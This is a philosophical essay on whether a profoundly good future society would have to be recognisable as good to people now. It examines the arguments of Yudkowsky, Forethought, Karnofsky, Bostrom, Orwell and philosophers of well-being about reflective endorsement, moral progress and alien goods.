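# Whether a Utopia People Would Endorse Must Be Recognisable to Them Now

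## The two claims and why they seem to conflict

A utopia is a profoundly good future society. The word need not imply perfection or impossibility, though some writers prefer "eutopia", the good place, to avoid those associations. People who take the prospect seriously often believe that such a society would differ so much from the present that people now would find it baffling or repellent. They also believe that people would endorse it on reflection, that is, after learning, thinking and maturing more. Whether both beliefs can be true is a question in ethics and in metaethics, the study of what it is for anything to be good.

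Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, illustrates both claims with a case from the past. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he imagines Benjamin Franklin brought to the early twenty-first century. He supposes Franklin is clever enough to agree that life has improved since his day, but also expects him to be amazed, disgusted and frightened. A future that went well would affect people now in the same way, because it was better and not because of a hidden flaw.

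One contributor to *utopian hope versus reality*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, doubts that a visitor from the past would come to approve of the present. He might welcome long lives, rare violence and sixty years without war in Western Europe, yet like none of the changes in culture or norms. His own values would be nearly extinct, and the contributor sees no reason to think that understanding the natural world better would lead him to adopt ours. Yudkowsky and this critic are both guessing about people nobody can ask, so the example illustrates the two beliefs but doesn't show that they are compatible.

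### The argument

The case that they do not fit has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The best futures would baffle or repel people now.
2. A future is good by our lights only if we would endorse it.
3. People do not endorse what baffles or repels them.
4. So the best futures are not good by our lights.

How much premise 1 matters depends on how good a familiar future could be. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, counts a future as near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It argues that only a narrow range of futures achieve even half. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, William MacAskill introduces a companion essay and adds that people would have to work out what is morally best even where the answer is "initially counterintuitive or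 strange". If that is right, settling for a pleasant and familiar world could mean losing most of the value that was attainable. But it matters little that the very best futures are strange if plenty of familiar ones come close to them.

Premise 2 makes endorsement necessary but not sufficient. It rules out only a future that is good by a person's own standards even though that person would never approve of it. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people at any one time, with no war and hardly any suffering. It argues that even this society could be making a grave moral error without noticing, perhaps in how it treats digital minds or in how many people it creates. Someone who accepts premise 2 can also accept this argument.

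Franklin is a counterexample to Premise 3, even though it sounds like a truism. As Yudkowsky describes him, he is disgusted and frightened but still approves. Holden Karnofsky finds a similar mixture in Cold Takes' *visualizing utopia*, where he arranges possible utopias on a spectrum. At the conservative end is the status quo plus a few contained changes, which is clearly an improvement but inspires nobody. The radical end sounds more perfect but also scarier. Since people can fear a utopia and still approve of it, a defender of the argument has to make a small concession. The defender can say that Franklin approves because long life and good health were already good by his own standards, and that he would have no basis for approval if the future contained nothing he already valued.

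Premise 3 now covers only futures in which people can see nothing good, or not enough good to outweigh what repels them, so premise 1 has to become stronger to match. It must claim that the best futures would be alien rather than merely shocking, in the sense that people as they are now could not recognise them as good at all.

### Who endorses, and in what sense

Even the repaired argument depends on what "we" and "would endorse" mean in premise 2. If "we" are the people alive now, judging as they are, the argument is valid. If "we" are the same people after they have learned more and grown up further, premises 1 and 3 establish only that they do not endorse the future yet. The conclusion then requires a further premise, that their bafflement or disgust would remain after the learning and growing, and nothing in the original premises supports it.

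"We" could also include the people who will live in that future, but that resolves the conflict too easily. People tend to approve of much of the society they grow up in, and a government that controlled upbringing closely enough could probably win approval for almost anything. It also matters whether "we" means each person or humanity as a whole, because a minority might never love a world that most people would come to love.

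Present and possible approval correspond to actual and hypothetical endorsement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates the difference with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want his volition. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and had matured further.

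Two of Yudkowsky's reasons for saying that Fred wants box B are that Fred would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was, and that after taking A he will wish he had taken B. Informed choice and later approval amount to the same thing in Fred's case, but they can differ when the choice is between whole societies. A person might live for decades in a strange future and look back with satisfaction, even though no better-informed version of their earlier self would have chosen it. Anyone who says that people "would endorse" a utopia should specify which of the two they mean, because later satisfaction is much easier to produce.

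People can also endorse a process without endorsing its outcome. A defendant may think a jury trial is the right way to settle the charge and still think the verdict is wrong. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on this distinction. He says the purpose of extrapolating humanity's volition is to ask what solution people want, which he distinguishes from describing a nice place to live. Someone could therefore approve today of a careful, reversible process of collective deliberation with no idea where it would lead, and could be appalled by a snapshot of the result. Their approval of the process is actual, present and informed. The four-line argument does not address whether that approval extends to the result, because premise 2 is only about futures.

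### Baffled or repelled

Premises 1 and 3 do not distinguish disgust from bafflement. An eighteenth-century visitor could understand that two men had married each other and be disgusted, but he would not understand a dispute about encryption. His disgust includes a judgement, which may be mistaken, whereas being baffled by something does not mean he has rejected it. He does not endorse what he sees in either case, but only his disgust is any evidence against it.

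Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained the wish, as Fred would about the box. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the point became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, the present person finds the wish "not outrageous or annoying, but blankly incomprehensible", and only somebody who had changed a great deal could see the good in it.

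Medium distance does not require exotic technology. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. He actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his plan. The Fred who wants Steve dead would be annoyed to hear this and might well deny it, though he could understand it.

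A future can therefore be recognisable as good now, after an explanation, or only after long growth, and the argument has a different force in each case. If an explanation would be enough, the reaction described in premise 3 might change within hours. If recognition needs years of education, a person can at least follow the first steps and judge whether they seem sound. The hard cases require so much growth that people now have only a description, such as "what you would want if you had grown enough", and they could not tell from it whether the future was a wonderful world or a badly botched extrapolation.

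### What endorsement has to do with goodness

So far, this report has used "good by our lights" in place of "good". Realists and subjectivists disagree mainly about whether that substitution is justified.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as holding that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. Many realists add that the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, and this addition is what matters for utopia. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains it with a diamond worth $1,000. The diamond is made of carbon whatever people believe, and everyone could be wrong about that, but it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. A realist in this stronger sense thinks that how good a future is, like what the diamond is made of, does not depend on what people believe. Kirwin's *Value Realism and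 Idiosyncrasy* describes value in this sense as "discovered, encountered, out in the world".

A subjectivist thinks that goodness is more like the price, in that people's attitudes help make it what it is. (Some philosophers use the word only for the narrower theory that "stealing is wrong" simply means "I disapprove of stealing".) The version most relevant to utopia comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who holds in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999) that values are exactly those things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. People under ordinary conditions may therefore value the wrong things. Lewis lists five questions that his formula raises, and the answers to two of them determine whether the argument about utopia succeeds: who "we" are, and which conditions are ideal.

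Both camps have many supporters among philosophers. Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* that 62% of respondents to a 2020 survey of nearly 2,000 philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, the question offered only those two labels, so the figures do not show how many of the 62% think goodness is independent of what anyone would endorse. The puzzle also has to take another form for some anti-realists. Error theorists hold that no moral claim is true, so for them no future is morally good, and non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth.

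For the realist, endorsement is at most evidence that a future is good. People ordinarily suppose that their moral disapproval, however sincere, could turn out to be misguided, and history gives them reason to. Forethought points out that most people since the rise of farming have lived amid slavery, the subjugation of women or comparable wrongs, and that the wrong was often not obvious even to the victims. A realist can therefore accept the argument's conclusion that the best futures are not good by our standards without being troubled by it, since the realist thinks those standards are poor.

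The realist still faces a serious practical difficulty. If people cannot recognise the best futures, it is unclear how anyone could aim at them. Strangeness is no guide because, as Yudkowsky himself insists, the great majority of possible changes lead towards disorder, and very few discomforts come from things getting better. Knowing which futures are best might not be enough either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks whether people with power would arrive at an accurate view of the good and also whether that view would move them to act. A true account of a very alien good could fail to motivate even people who believed it.

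For the subjectivist, the problem is logical. If attitudes make a future good, then "the best futures" in premise 1 already means the ones that rank highest by our lights, and the conclusion is that these are not good by our lights. One of the premises must be false or mean something other than it seemed to. A subjectivist who goes by people's present attitudes will deny premise 1, since a future that repels everyone now is bad by that measure. Lewis's kind of subjectivist need not deny it if ideal conditions include a good deal of learning and growth, because people's present reactions then settle very little.

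Allowing for growth raises its own difficulty, because growth changes people's dispositions as well as their information. Someone who comes to love what once disgusted them may have discovered what they valued all along or started to value something else. Lewis denies that his theory implies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he concedes that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying this.

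### Ways out

One way to avoid the conclusion is to reject premise 1. Someone could argue that the best futures would be recognisable now in the respects that matter, however odd their details, but they would have to explain why people now would not experience a shock like Franklin's. They could instead argue that some familiar future would be nearly as good as any, which would require showing that the target is less narrow than Forethought claims.

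A realist can easily give up premise 2, having never thought that goodness depends on anyone's approval. But doing so removes a safeguard against bad proposals. If a future can be good even though nobody would ever endorse it, the fact that everyone recoils from a proposal no longer shows that it is bad, and its advocates can dismiss that reaction.

Anyone who wants to keep both original beliefs will probably have to reinterpret premise 3 as a claim about people as they are now. Reflection or growth could then remove the bafflement and disgust it describes. But brainwashing would remove them too, so anyone who takes this approach must explain which changes in a person count as growth.

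## Why a much better future would look strange

The argument requires the best futures to be alien, not merely shocking. Writers who expect a strange future give four reasons: the present would have shocked earlier people, every society overlooks serious wrongs, greater abilities might open up goods that nobody can yet imagine, and no author has described a utopia that most readers would want to live in. Some of these reasons support only the much weaker claim that the future would be shocking.

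### What history suggests

Much of what people now count as progress would have shocked their ancestors. If progress continues, it will presumably bring changes that would shock people now.

Franklin illustrates this, but *Eutopia is Scary* also has examples of the past seeming strange to people today. Someone who watches a film from 1950 may see a man slap a woman, and in the sixteenth century people set cats on fire for entertainment. Yudkowsky finds films from the 1940s and 1950s more alien than recent ones set centuries from now. This is probably because screenwriters give people of the future present-day manners, so anyone who gets their idea of the future from films will underestimate how odd it could be.

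The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made a similar claim soon after the First World War in *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*. He thought that almost any "biological invention", meaning a new relationship between people and other living things or between one person and another, would seem indecent to someone who had never heard of it. His example was milking. He thought a cow's milk should be a bond between mother and calf, but people take it and drink it or let it rot into cheese. To show how disgusting this could seem, he suggested imagining drinking one of the cow's other secretions. Yet his contemporaries found milking so natural that doing it by electricity seemed faintly improper, like drinking beer from a teacup. He concluded that a biological invention starts out as a perversion and ends as "a ritual supported by unquestioned beliefs and prejudices".

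Haldane claimed that people had got used to milking, not that they had examined it and found it acceptable. They could get used to a bad invention in the same way. The New Atlantis' *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* makes the related complaint that Haldane never states a moral goal for judging progress, and that technological change therefore becomes an end in itself.

The main objection to the argument from history is that people judge the past by their present values. Suppose a society's values had no tendency to improve and moved at random, like a point on a line that goes one step left or right each generation. After n generations, the point will typically be about √n steps from where it began. A generation looking back would therefore find its ancestors of four generations ago about two steps away, and those of a hundred generations ago about ten. Any generation that treats distance from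 its own values as error would see history as gradual progress toward the truth, with its own values as the endpoint.

Earlier people would see the present as a decline. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, notes that many people in the past, judging by their own moral outlooks, would condemn the present for its disrespect towards elders or its loss of honour and warrior virtues. Others would be appalled that their own religion or empire had failed to dominate the world. Franklin would be shocked whether values had improved since his day or merely changed, so his shock is not evidence of improvement.

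Philosophers who write about moral progress have looked for a standard that distinguishes it from aimless change. Michele Moody-Adams holds that people make moral progress largely by gaining a deeper grasp of moral concepts they already have, such as justice, and by building institutions that put those concepts into practice more fully. Philip Kitcher treats ethics as a way of dealing with the problems of living together, and he counts a change as progress if it solves such a problem, even if it brings no final goal closer. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell emphasise extending moral concern to people whom a society had excluded.

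Moody-Adams and Kitcher have a good answer to the objection, because people in the past could have applied their standards. An abolitionist in 1780 could appeal to ideas of liberty that slaveholders professed, and people who suffer from a problem can usually tell when it has gone. Buchanan and Powell's standard of inclusion is more vulnerable, since modern liberals prize inclusion and many of their ancestors did not, though the people those ancestors excluded would often have welcomed it.

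A change was not alien if it made sense in terms available at the time. An enslaved person in 1780 needed no moral education to see what was good about abolition. The least controversial cases of progress are even easier to recognise. Haldane points out that most people four centuries before him died in childhood, whereas his contemporaries lived to forty-five on average. No parent in 1500 would have needed persuading that this was better. The changes that would have baffled earlier people most, perhaps those in religion and sexual custom, are also the ones that depend most on present values to count as progress. So history gives fairly good reason to expect a better future to be shocking, but not much reason to expect it to be alien.

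### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

If people now are doing something terrible without realising it, a better society would have stopped doing it. It would forbid things that seem innocent today, or require things that seem pointless, and a visitor from the present might not understand why.

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that our own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe, by which he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He argues that almost every past society committed such wrongs, and that many of the people involved sincerely believed they were behaving well. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it would be naive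 to suppose that the present generation is the first to get everything right, especially since its parents plainly did not.

Haldane is a good example of this. A few pages before his remark about unquestioned prejudices, he counts a shift in men's taste from an African to a European type of woman among the great biological inventions of prehistory. He adds that certain races have yet to make this shift.

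Williams's other argument uses probability rather than history. Suppose someone is 95% confident that abortion is not a moral catastrophe, and equally confident about the prison system and thirteen other practices. If the fifteen judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the power of fifteen, or about 46%. This person should therefore think it slightly more likely than not that at least one of the practices is catastrophic, while remaining confident that any particular one is not.

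He considers that figure too generous, because a full list would be much longer and because many of the possible errors lie on opposite sides of the same question. On the question of who has moral standing, for instance, he describes three ways in which the United States might be going wrong:

- If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the country has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for decades.
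- If the wrongness of killing depends on how conscious the victim is, and a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a person, the slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year is a comparable disaster.
- If neither fetuses nor animals matter, then about a million women a year are upending their lives to continue accidental pregnancies, in part because their culture has taught them, wrongly, that they should.

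The result depends on assuming that the fifteen judgements are independent. If they were either all right or all wrong, the chance that they were all right would be 95%. Real moral errors are probably partly correlated, since a single bad habit of thought, such as indifference to outsiders, can produce several of them.

The historical argument can avoid the objection to the appeal to progress, because although Williams condemns the Romans by modern standards, he doesn't need those standards. Past societies gave conflicting answers about slavery, war, punishment and worship, and if there are moral facts, those answers cannot all be true. Most societies must therefore have been wrong about something, whoever was right. This assumes moral realism, as Williams acknowledges. A similar worry remains without it, because people can also be wrong about the preferences they would have after ideal reflection,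 which MacAskill suggests an anti-realist can substitute for the correct moral view.

How strange the corrected society would look depends on what the error was. If it was the treatment of farm animals, plenty of people already understand the case for change, and the rest could quickly follow it. Williams also mentions the possibility, which most readers will never have considered, that the bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain lets one conscious mind give orders to another. If so, the United States contains some 300 million slaves whom nobody has noticed. A society organised around freeing them would look bizarre, but a visitor who heard the explanation would understand what the people there were trying to do.

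Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, extend the worry from wrongdoing to missed opportunities. They use "moral catastrophe" more broadly than Williams, for any sufficiently large loss of value, whether or not many people share the blame. For example, their common-sense utopia of a hundred billion free and happy people might be a catastrophe in this sense because it was too small. Few people today feel that a happy society would be better if it contained more people, even if those people would be glad to be alive. Some decisions also have no safe option. If future people own digital minds as people now own software, they may be treating those minds terribly. If they give the minds the vote, the minds could soon outnumber human beings and take control of society, which on some moral views would mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

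One mistake could remove most of a society's value if value is the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, perhaps freedom, happiness, variety, population and the treatment of digital minds, each scored from 0 to 1. A society that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.82, but multiplying the scores gives it a value of only 0.1. A society that scores 0.9 on all five does far better, with a value of about 0.59.

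Moorhouse and MacAskill then suppose that each of the five scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average score is 0.5, but because the scores are multiplied together, the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034. One better than 99.9% has a value of about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures reach half that value.

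The value of a future need not be the product of its five scores. If it were their average, the expected value would be 0.5, and failing completely on one factor would reduce the total by at most a fifth of the maximum. In support of the multiplicative model, Forethought compares the future to a life in which everything goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression. Such a life is much worse than it might have been, but it is far from obvious that friendship and good work are worth almost nothing to the person living it. The scores may not be independent either, since a society thoughtful enough to treat digital minds well might also think carefully about population. In the sequel, Forethought warns against concluding that great futures are unlikely, since very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

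A more basic objection here is that a future can be hard to achieve without being strange. A future that scored highly on freedom, happiness and variety might be very hard to achieve, but people now could easily see what was good about it. Under the model, the best futures would be strange only if people now would not recognise at least one of the factors as valuable.

Some moral views imply that the best future would look strange to us. Suppose value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation puts to good use. By Forethought's count, about 20 billion galaxies lie within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Some particular arrangement of matter would produce more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best future would contain as many copies of it as possible. It might be a planet that lasts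 for an epoch, or a computer no bigger than a sugar cube that produces a short burst of simple bliss. Almost anyone alive today would find a universe full of these computers alien.

Many people will see this as a reason to reject the view. The view also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can seem fanatical, but they argue that most views on which value has an upper limit are demanding too. On one natural version, a future that devoted even one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things would not be mostly great. But the wish to remove the last traces of suffering from the universe is easy to understand, so a view can be extremely demanding without requiring anything strange.

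Their way of measuring value is also open to criticism. On their definition, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first future and early extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. The claim that a common-sense utopia has less than half the available value therefore implies that a 50–50 gamble between the best achievable future and early extinction is better than having that utopia for certain. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious. People who would much prefer the guaranteed hundred billion happy lives may reasonably conclude that the common-sense utopia already has most of the value that matters.

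MacAskill concludes that people should act as though they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and should aim for a position from which society could find out. This is a good reason not to commit to a blueprint, but it does not imply that the best futures would be alien, because people who have no idea what a future would be like have no particular reason to think they would dislike it.

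### Apes and bananas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines apes discussing whether it would be good to become human. They look forward to having more bananas. They are right, since people can have as many bananas as they like, but the apes leave out music, science, novels and most kinds of joke. They could not have included these, because appreciating them takes something like a human mind.

The argument is that people now may be in the same position as the apes. The thoughts, feelings and activities open to humans are probably a small part of what is possible, and minds with much greater capacities might enjoy kinds of goods that no human has encountered. People who tried to imagine such a future would list more of what they already like and miss most of what made it good. If this is right, the most important features of the best futures would baffle people today. That comes much closer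 to what the argument about utopia requires than anything in the historical record does.

Human experience provides some indirect evidence. Forethought quotes Bertrand Russell as saying that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. In a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, over half said the first was at least twice as intense as the second. If brains as alike as Russell's and Dostoevsky's can produce such intense experiences, more complex minds might have far more intense ones. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would really have made the trade, and people have no obvious way to measure whether one experience is twice as intense as another. The examples also concern more of a familiar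 good, and someone who has been in love can form some idea of a greater love, whereas an ape can't form an idea of a novel.

Greater capacities might also add little because human values are limited. An ape could say that apes care about bananas, and that a creature who preferred string quartets would be a different creature with different tastes. Likewise, if people care mainly about love, play, comfort and good company, a mind a thousand times more powerful might have few uses for its extra power that they would value.

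In a passage from his book *Deep Utopia*, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom allows that a reader might find nothing more of interest in Shakespeare after a few decades, and that people might run out of profound truths within their reach. But the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on someone's two-hundredth birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. If most lasting human goods are like tea in this way, a good future could be very long and very pleasant and still be easy to recognise.

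But not all human values are like this. Greater capacities would help a person who wants to understand the universe, and that person cannot know in advance what they will learn. If the truths within human reach are limited, as Bostrom supposes, a curious person has a reason to want a larger mind. An ordinary, present-day value can therefore lead to discoveries and ways of thinking that the person would not have understood at the start. Whether that makes the future alien depends on how it is described, because they would still understand why someone wanted to make those discoveries.

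The analogy also has a weakness. Everyone who says that apes would gain by becoming human is human, and nobody has been both ape and human. People may well be right that novels are worth having, but they are judging the change by values it produced, just as they do when they look back at the eighteenth century.

### Utopias that nobody wants to live in

Writers have imagined ideal societies for centuries, and readers mostly dislike the societies they describe. This may be because a truly good society would be so different from the present that nobody can picture it, so anything a writer can describe will be a poor substitute.

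George Orwell, writing in the weekly *Tribune* as John Freeman (1943), called favourable utopias "invariably unappetising". He observed that everyone wants to be rid of war, dirt, disease and overwork, yet hardly anyone wants to live in the world H. G. Wells imagined without them. He found Swift's utopia in *Gulliver's Travels* no more appealing. Its inhabitants, the Houyhnhnms, are rational horses whose lives are so calm and reasonable that they seem rather glad to die. By contrast, he found the poor Cratchit family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* convincingly happy, because for once they have enough to eat and Christmas comes only once a year.

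Orwell concluded that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only by contrast with something worse. Poor and overworked people pictured heaven as a place of rest with streets of gold. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. He did not decide whether happiness itself depends on contrast. If it does, a world without hardship would be as dull as it sounds, but if people are only unable to imagine lasting happiness, a utopia might still be delightful to live in. He said the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood rather than happiness, and that trying to foresee the details only confused matters.

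In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky argues that utopias sound unappealing because of how they are described. His example is a summary of *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community where people work four hours a day, eat well and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and music. Each sentence of the summary sounds like an improvement on ordinary life, but when he pictures the whole, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain. He thinks described utopias tend to sound dull because they leave out the conflict and challenge that give people stories, jokes and friendships. They sound homogeneous because a writer can depict only a few ways of life, each of which appeals to a minority. They also sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not list, and a fictional world is bound to leave some of these out.

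He also gathered descriptions of utopias from existing writings, mostly fiction, added several of his own, and had several hundred people rate them on a five-point scale through Positly, an online service that recruits study participants. None averaged as high as 4. In the best-scoring one, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anybody else, and everyone could afford what they needed and had strong friendships. This surprised him because the respondents were overwhelmingly left-wing. A utopia centred on government scored very badly. He reports in a follow-up on Cold Takes that single features of a good society scored much higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all averaged 4.5 or more.

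These results suggest that the descriptions are at least part of the problem. Respondents liked parts of the utopias more than whole utopias, and their favourite whole utopia left most of daily life for the reader to fill in. Many respondents could also have loved a utopia that averaged below 4. If half gave it 5 and half gave it 2, the average would be 3.5.

But the gap between parts and wholes could also reflect a real difficulty. People can easily approve of ending hunger when nobody has mentioned what else would change. A complete society has to balance things people want, such as security and adventure or equality and freedom to trade, and people disagree about how. A vaguer description avoids the disagreement without resolving it. Karnofsky finds that describing a utopia more concretely makes it easier to picture but harder to like.

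He also says that a description of today's world could easily sound like a horrible dystopia to most people who lived a thousand years ago, though he believes that it is probably much better than theirs. If he is right, people may well dislike the description of a good future, so their dislike is weak evidence against that future. It is equally weak evidence that good futures are strange, because a poor description could make even a familiar world sound unpleasant. But his most cautious utopia, on Cold Takes, is the present world without cancer, which almost anyone would welcome and nobody would find alien. People have trouble only with descriptions of a great deal of change at once, and they might find the same changes easier if they lived through them one at a time.

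### Whether shock is a guide

In *Building Weirdtopia*, Yudkowsky proposes an exercise for imagining futures beyond what people already approve of. He observes that utopias and dystopias both confirm their authors' existing moral opinions. He suggests describing one of each and then a third society, a "weirdtopia", which offends those opinions but is arguably better than the utopia.

His example is about public understanding of science. In the utopia, everyone reads good popular science books, and great scientists are as famous as rock stars. In the dystopia, people consider science boring or treasonous. In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret so as not to spoil the surprises. Researchers work in private groups with fearsome initiation rites, and a person may know only very basic science but will have made revolutionary discoveries in it for themselves. Someone who believes in open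 knowledge will dislike this but can probably see its appeal. The example is shocking but not alien, and it would be hard for any exercise of this kind to produce an alien utopia, because people can't describe a good they are unable to recognise.

Yudkowsky had tried something similar at greater length while planning a work of fiction. As he recounts in *Eutopia is Scary*, he added every arguably good idea that offended him, including the abolition of textbooks, and found the resulting world so seductive that he had to resist it. He began to wonder whether his earlier proposals, all sober, safe and voluntary, were designed to reassure people in constant danger of death and would suit people without that fear less well. His experience suggests that a person's first reaction to an idea can be a poor guide to what they will think of it later. But he may have discovered something about a good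 society, or he may only have got used to the idea, as Haldane thought people had with milk. Yudkowsky suspects that an imagined world becomes a trap when it fits one person too well.

He also warns against treating shock as a sign that an idea is right. Suppose that ten of a thousand possible changes to society would be improvements, and that eight of those ten would shock people now, as would 792 of the other 990. Most improvements would then be shocking, as he claims, but only eight of the 800 shocking changes would be improvements. That is 1%, the same proportion as among all thousand changes, so people would learn nothing about whether to want a change from finding it shocking. If improvements were slightly less likely than other changes to shock people, shock would count slightly against a proposal.

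## Why a good future might have to be recognisable

Even if people's shock at a future is poor evidence against it, it may still matter whether they could ever see what was good about it. A society might be full of supposed benefits that appeal to nobody living in it. It might destroy things people love to make room for something better, or suit only beings whose interests are nothing like ours. Philosophers have based arguments on each of these worries, but most were writing about individual lives, valuable things that already exist or human enhancement, and their arguments do not always apply to a whole society.

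### Goods that leave a person cold

In *Facts and values*, first published in 1986, Railton (2003) discusses what is good for a person or a group rather than moral value. He claims that whatever is valuable in itself for someone must have some connection to what that person would find attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". This is the best-known version of the fit requirement (often called the resonance constraint), the claim that nothing is good for a person unless they could, under suitable conditions, come to care about it.

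An example in *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) makes the idea hard to reject. Samia writes for a newspaper only to earn a living. She doesn't enjoy writing or think it important, and it leaves her depressed and drained. Her wages are useful to her, but it is very hard to believe that writing is good for her in itself.

Applied to utopia, the argument goes like this:

1. Nothing is good in itself for a person unless they would find it at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware.
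2. An alien future would leave people now cold.
3. So an alien future would not be good for them.

This argument has the same gap as the original argument about utopia, because premise 1 is about people who are rational and aware, while premise 2 is about people as they are. Railton's version therefore permits an alien future if people would find something attractive in it once they understood it.

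How much the requirement permits depends on what "aware" covers. If it means knowing facts that a human brain can hold, something no human mind could appreciate is not good for any human being. If awareness can include having a larger mind, the requirement rules out almost nothing, but it is less clear that the person who finds the future attractive is still the person whose good was in question.

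Connie Rosati's "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996) contains a stricter, two-tier version, which Hawkins explains in detail. The first tier, which is close to Railton's version, requires that under ideal conditions for judging such things, the person would want the thing for their actual self, while looking at that self's situation as someone about to step into it. The second requires that they care about what they would want under those conditions when they are having an ordinary good day, awake, sober and not deluded, clinically depressed or overcome by emotion.

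The second tier protects people from a standpoint they have no reason to respect. Suppose a woman knows that ten years of isolation and sermons would make her love living in a monastery. If somebody described those years as ideal conditions for judging how to live, she could reply that she sees them as a way of wearing people down, so she doesn't care what she would want at the end of them.

Rosati's version requires people to respect the standpoint from which an alien future would look good, even if they cannot now see what is good about it. Most people probably care what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better, but fewer would care what they would want with a kind of mind they cannot imagine, and some would regard that as a question about somebody else. So the requirement is hardest to satisfy when people would have to grow the longest before recognising the future as good,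 because they may now find that later standpoint as baffling as the future itself.

Hawkins thinks Rosati's requirement is too strict even for ordinary goods. She doubts that any ideal conditions would reliably show a person everything that is good for them, and Rosati herself had raised similar doubts a year earlier. Even if such conditions existed, people would disagree about what they were. A devout man might defer to the version of himself who had prayed longest, and a scientist to the version who had read the most. Respecting certain conditions connects a person with their real good only if those conditions happen to reveal it. The problem is worse for a society of billions, who are unlikely to all defer to the same standpoint.

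Her own proposal separates goods a person already has from goods they could have. For something to be good for a person now, they must respond positively to it now, or it must belong to something they have an ongoing attachment to. If they are unaware of it, it must be something they would respond positively to if they knew. She places no similar condition on goods they could have, so a good life can be the best one open to a person even if they are not drawn to it in advance.

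She defends this with two examples of unhappy women. Maud is a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. If pleasure is the only thing that is good for people, Maud would do best to change her beliefs, but telling her how much pleasure she would then feel would not move her at all. Martha is an artist whose work draws on her bouts of depression. Medication would end them, alter her personality slightly and make her art much worse, but she would have healthy relationships and could succeed at other things. Even if this life would be better, Martha might feel nothing for it, because she cannot identify with the woman who would be living it. As Hawkins puts it, "we cannot always care about our future good from afar".

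If Hawkins is right, a utopia may baffle or repel people until they arrive, provided that they respond positively to it once they are there. Van der Deijl (2022), in *Can desire-satisfaction alienate our good?*, asks whether people must be attracted to a good only when they benefit from it or also when they are deliberating about it. If they need to be attracted only when they benefit, the requirement is easy to meet, and people conditioned to love their society would meet it too. Hawkins can accept this because she claims only that a positive response is necessary for something to be good, not that it is sufficient. But her requirement therefore cannot be used to distinguish a wonderful alien society from successful manipulation.

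In *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?*, Dorsey (2017) observes that nearly everyone finds the fit requirement plausible, but that there is surprisingly little reason to believe it. He still defends it, with his own argument based on the special relationship between valuers and what they value. According to Hawkins, part of his complaint is that many intuitions also count against the requirement, so its intuitive appeal cannot settle the matter. She thinks he exaggerates, because people who find the requirement appealing are seldom convinced by the supposed counterexamples.

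Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* raises two objections to the view that something is good for a person only if they value it. First, babies, cats and dogs probably cannot value anything in the relevant sense, yet a baby's health and happiness are surely good for the baby. Second, someone might spend a whole life eating, dancing, reading and playing, and enjoy all of it without ever valuing the enjoyment. The view implies that this enjoyment makes the life no better than one spent staring blankly at a wall. Fanciullo finds it much more plausible that the enjoyment did the person some good. He proposes that a good must come with some positive feeling, even if the person does not value the good itself.

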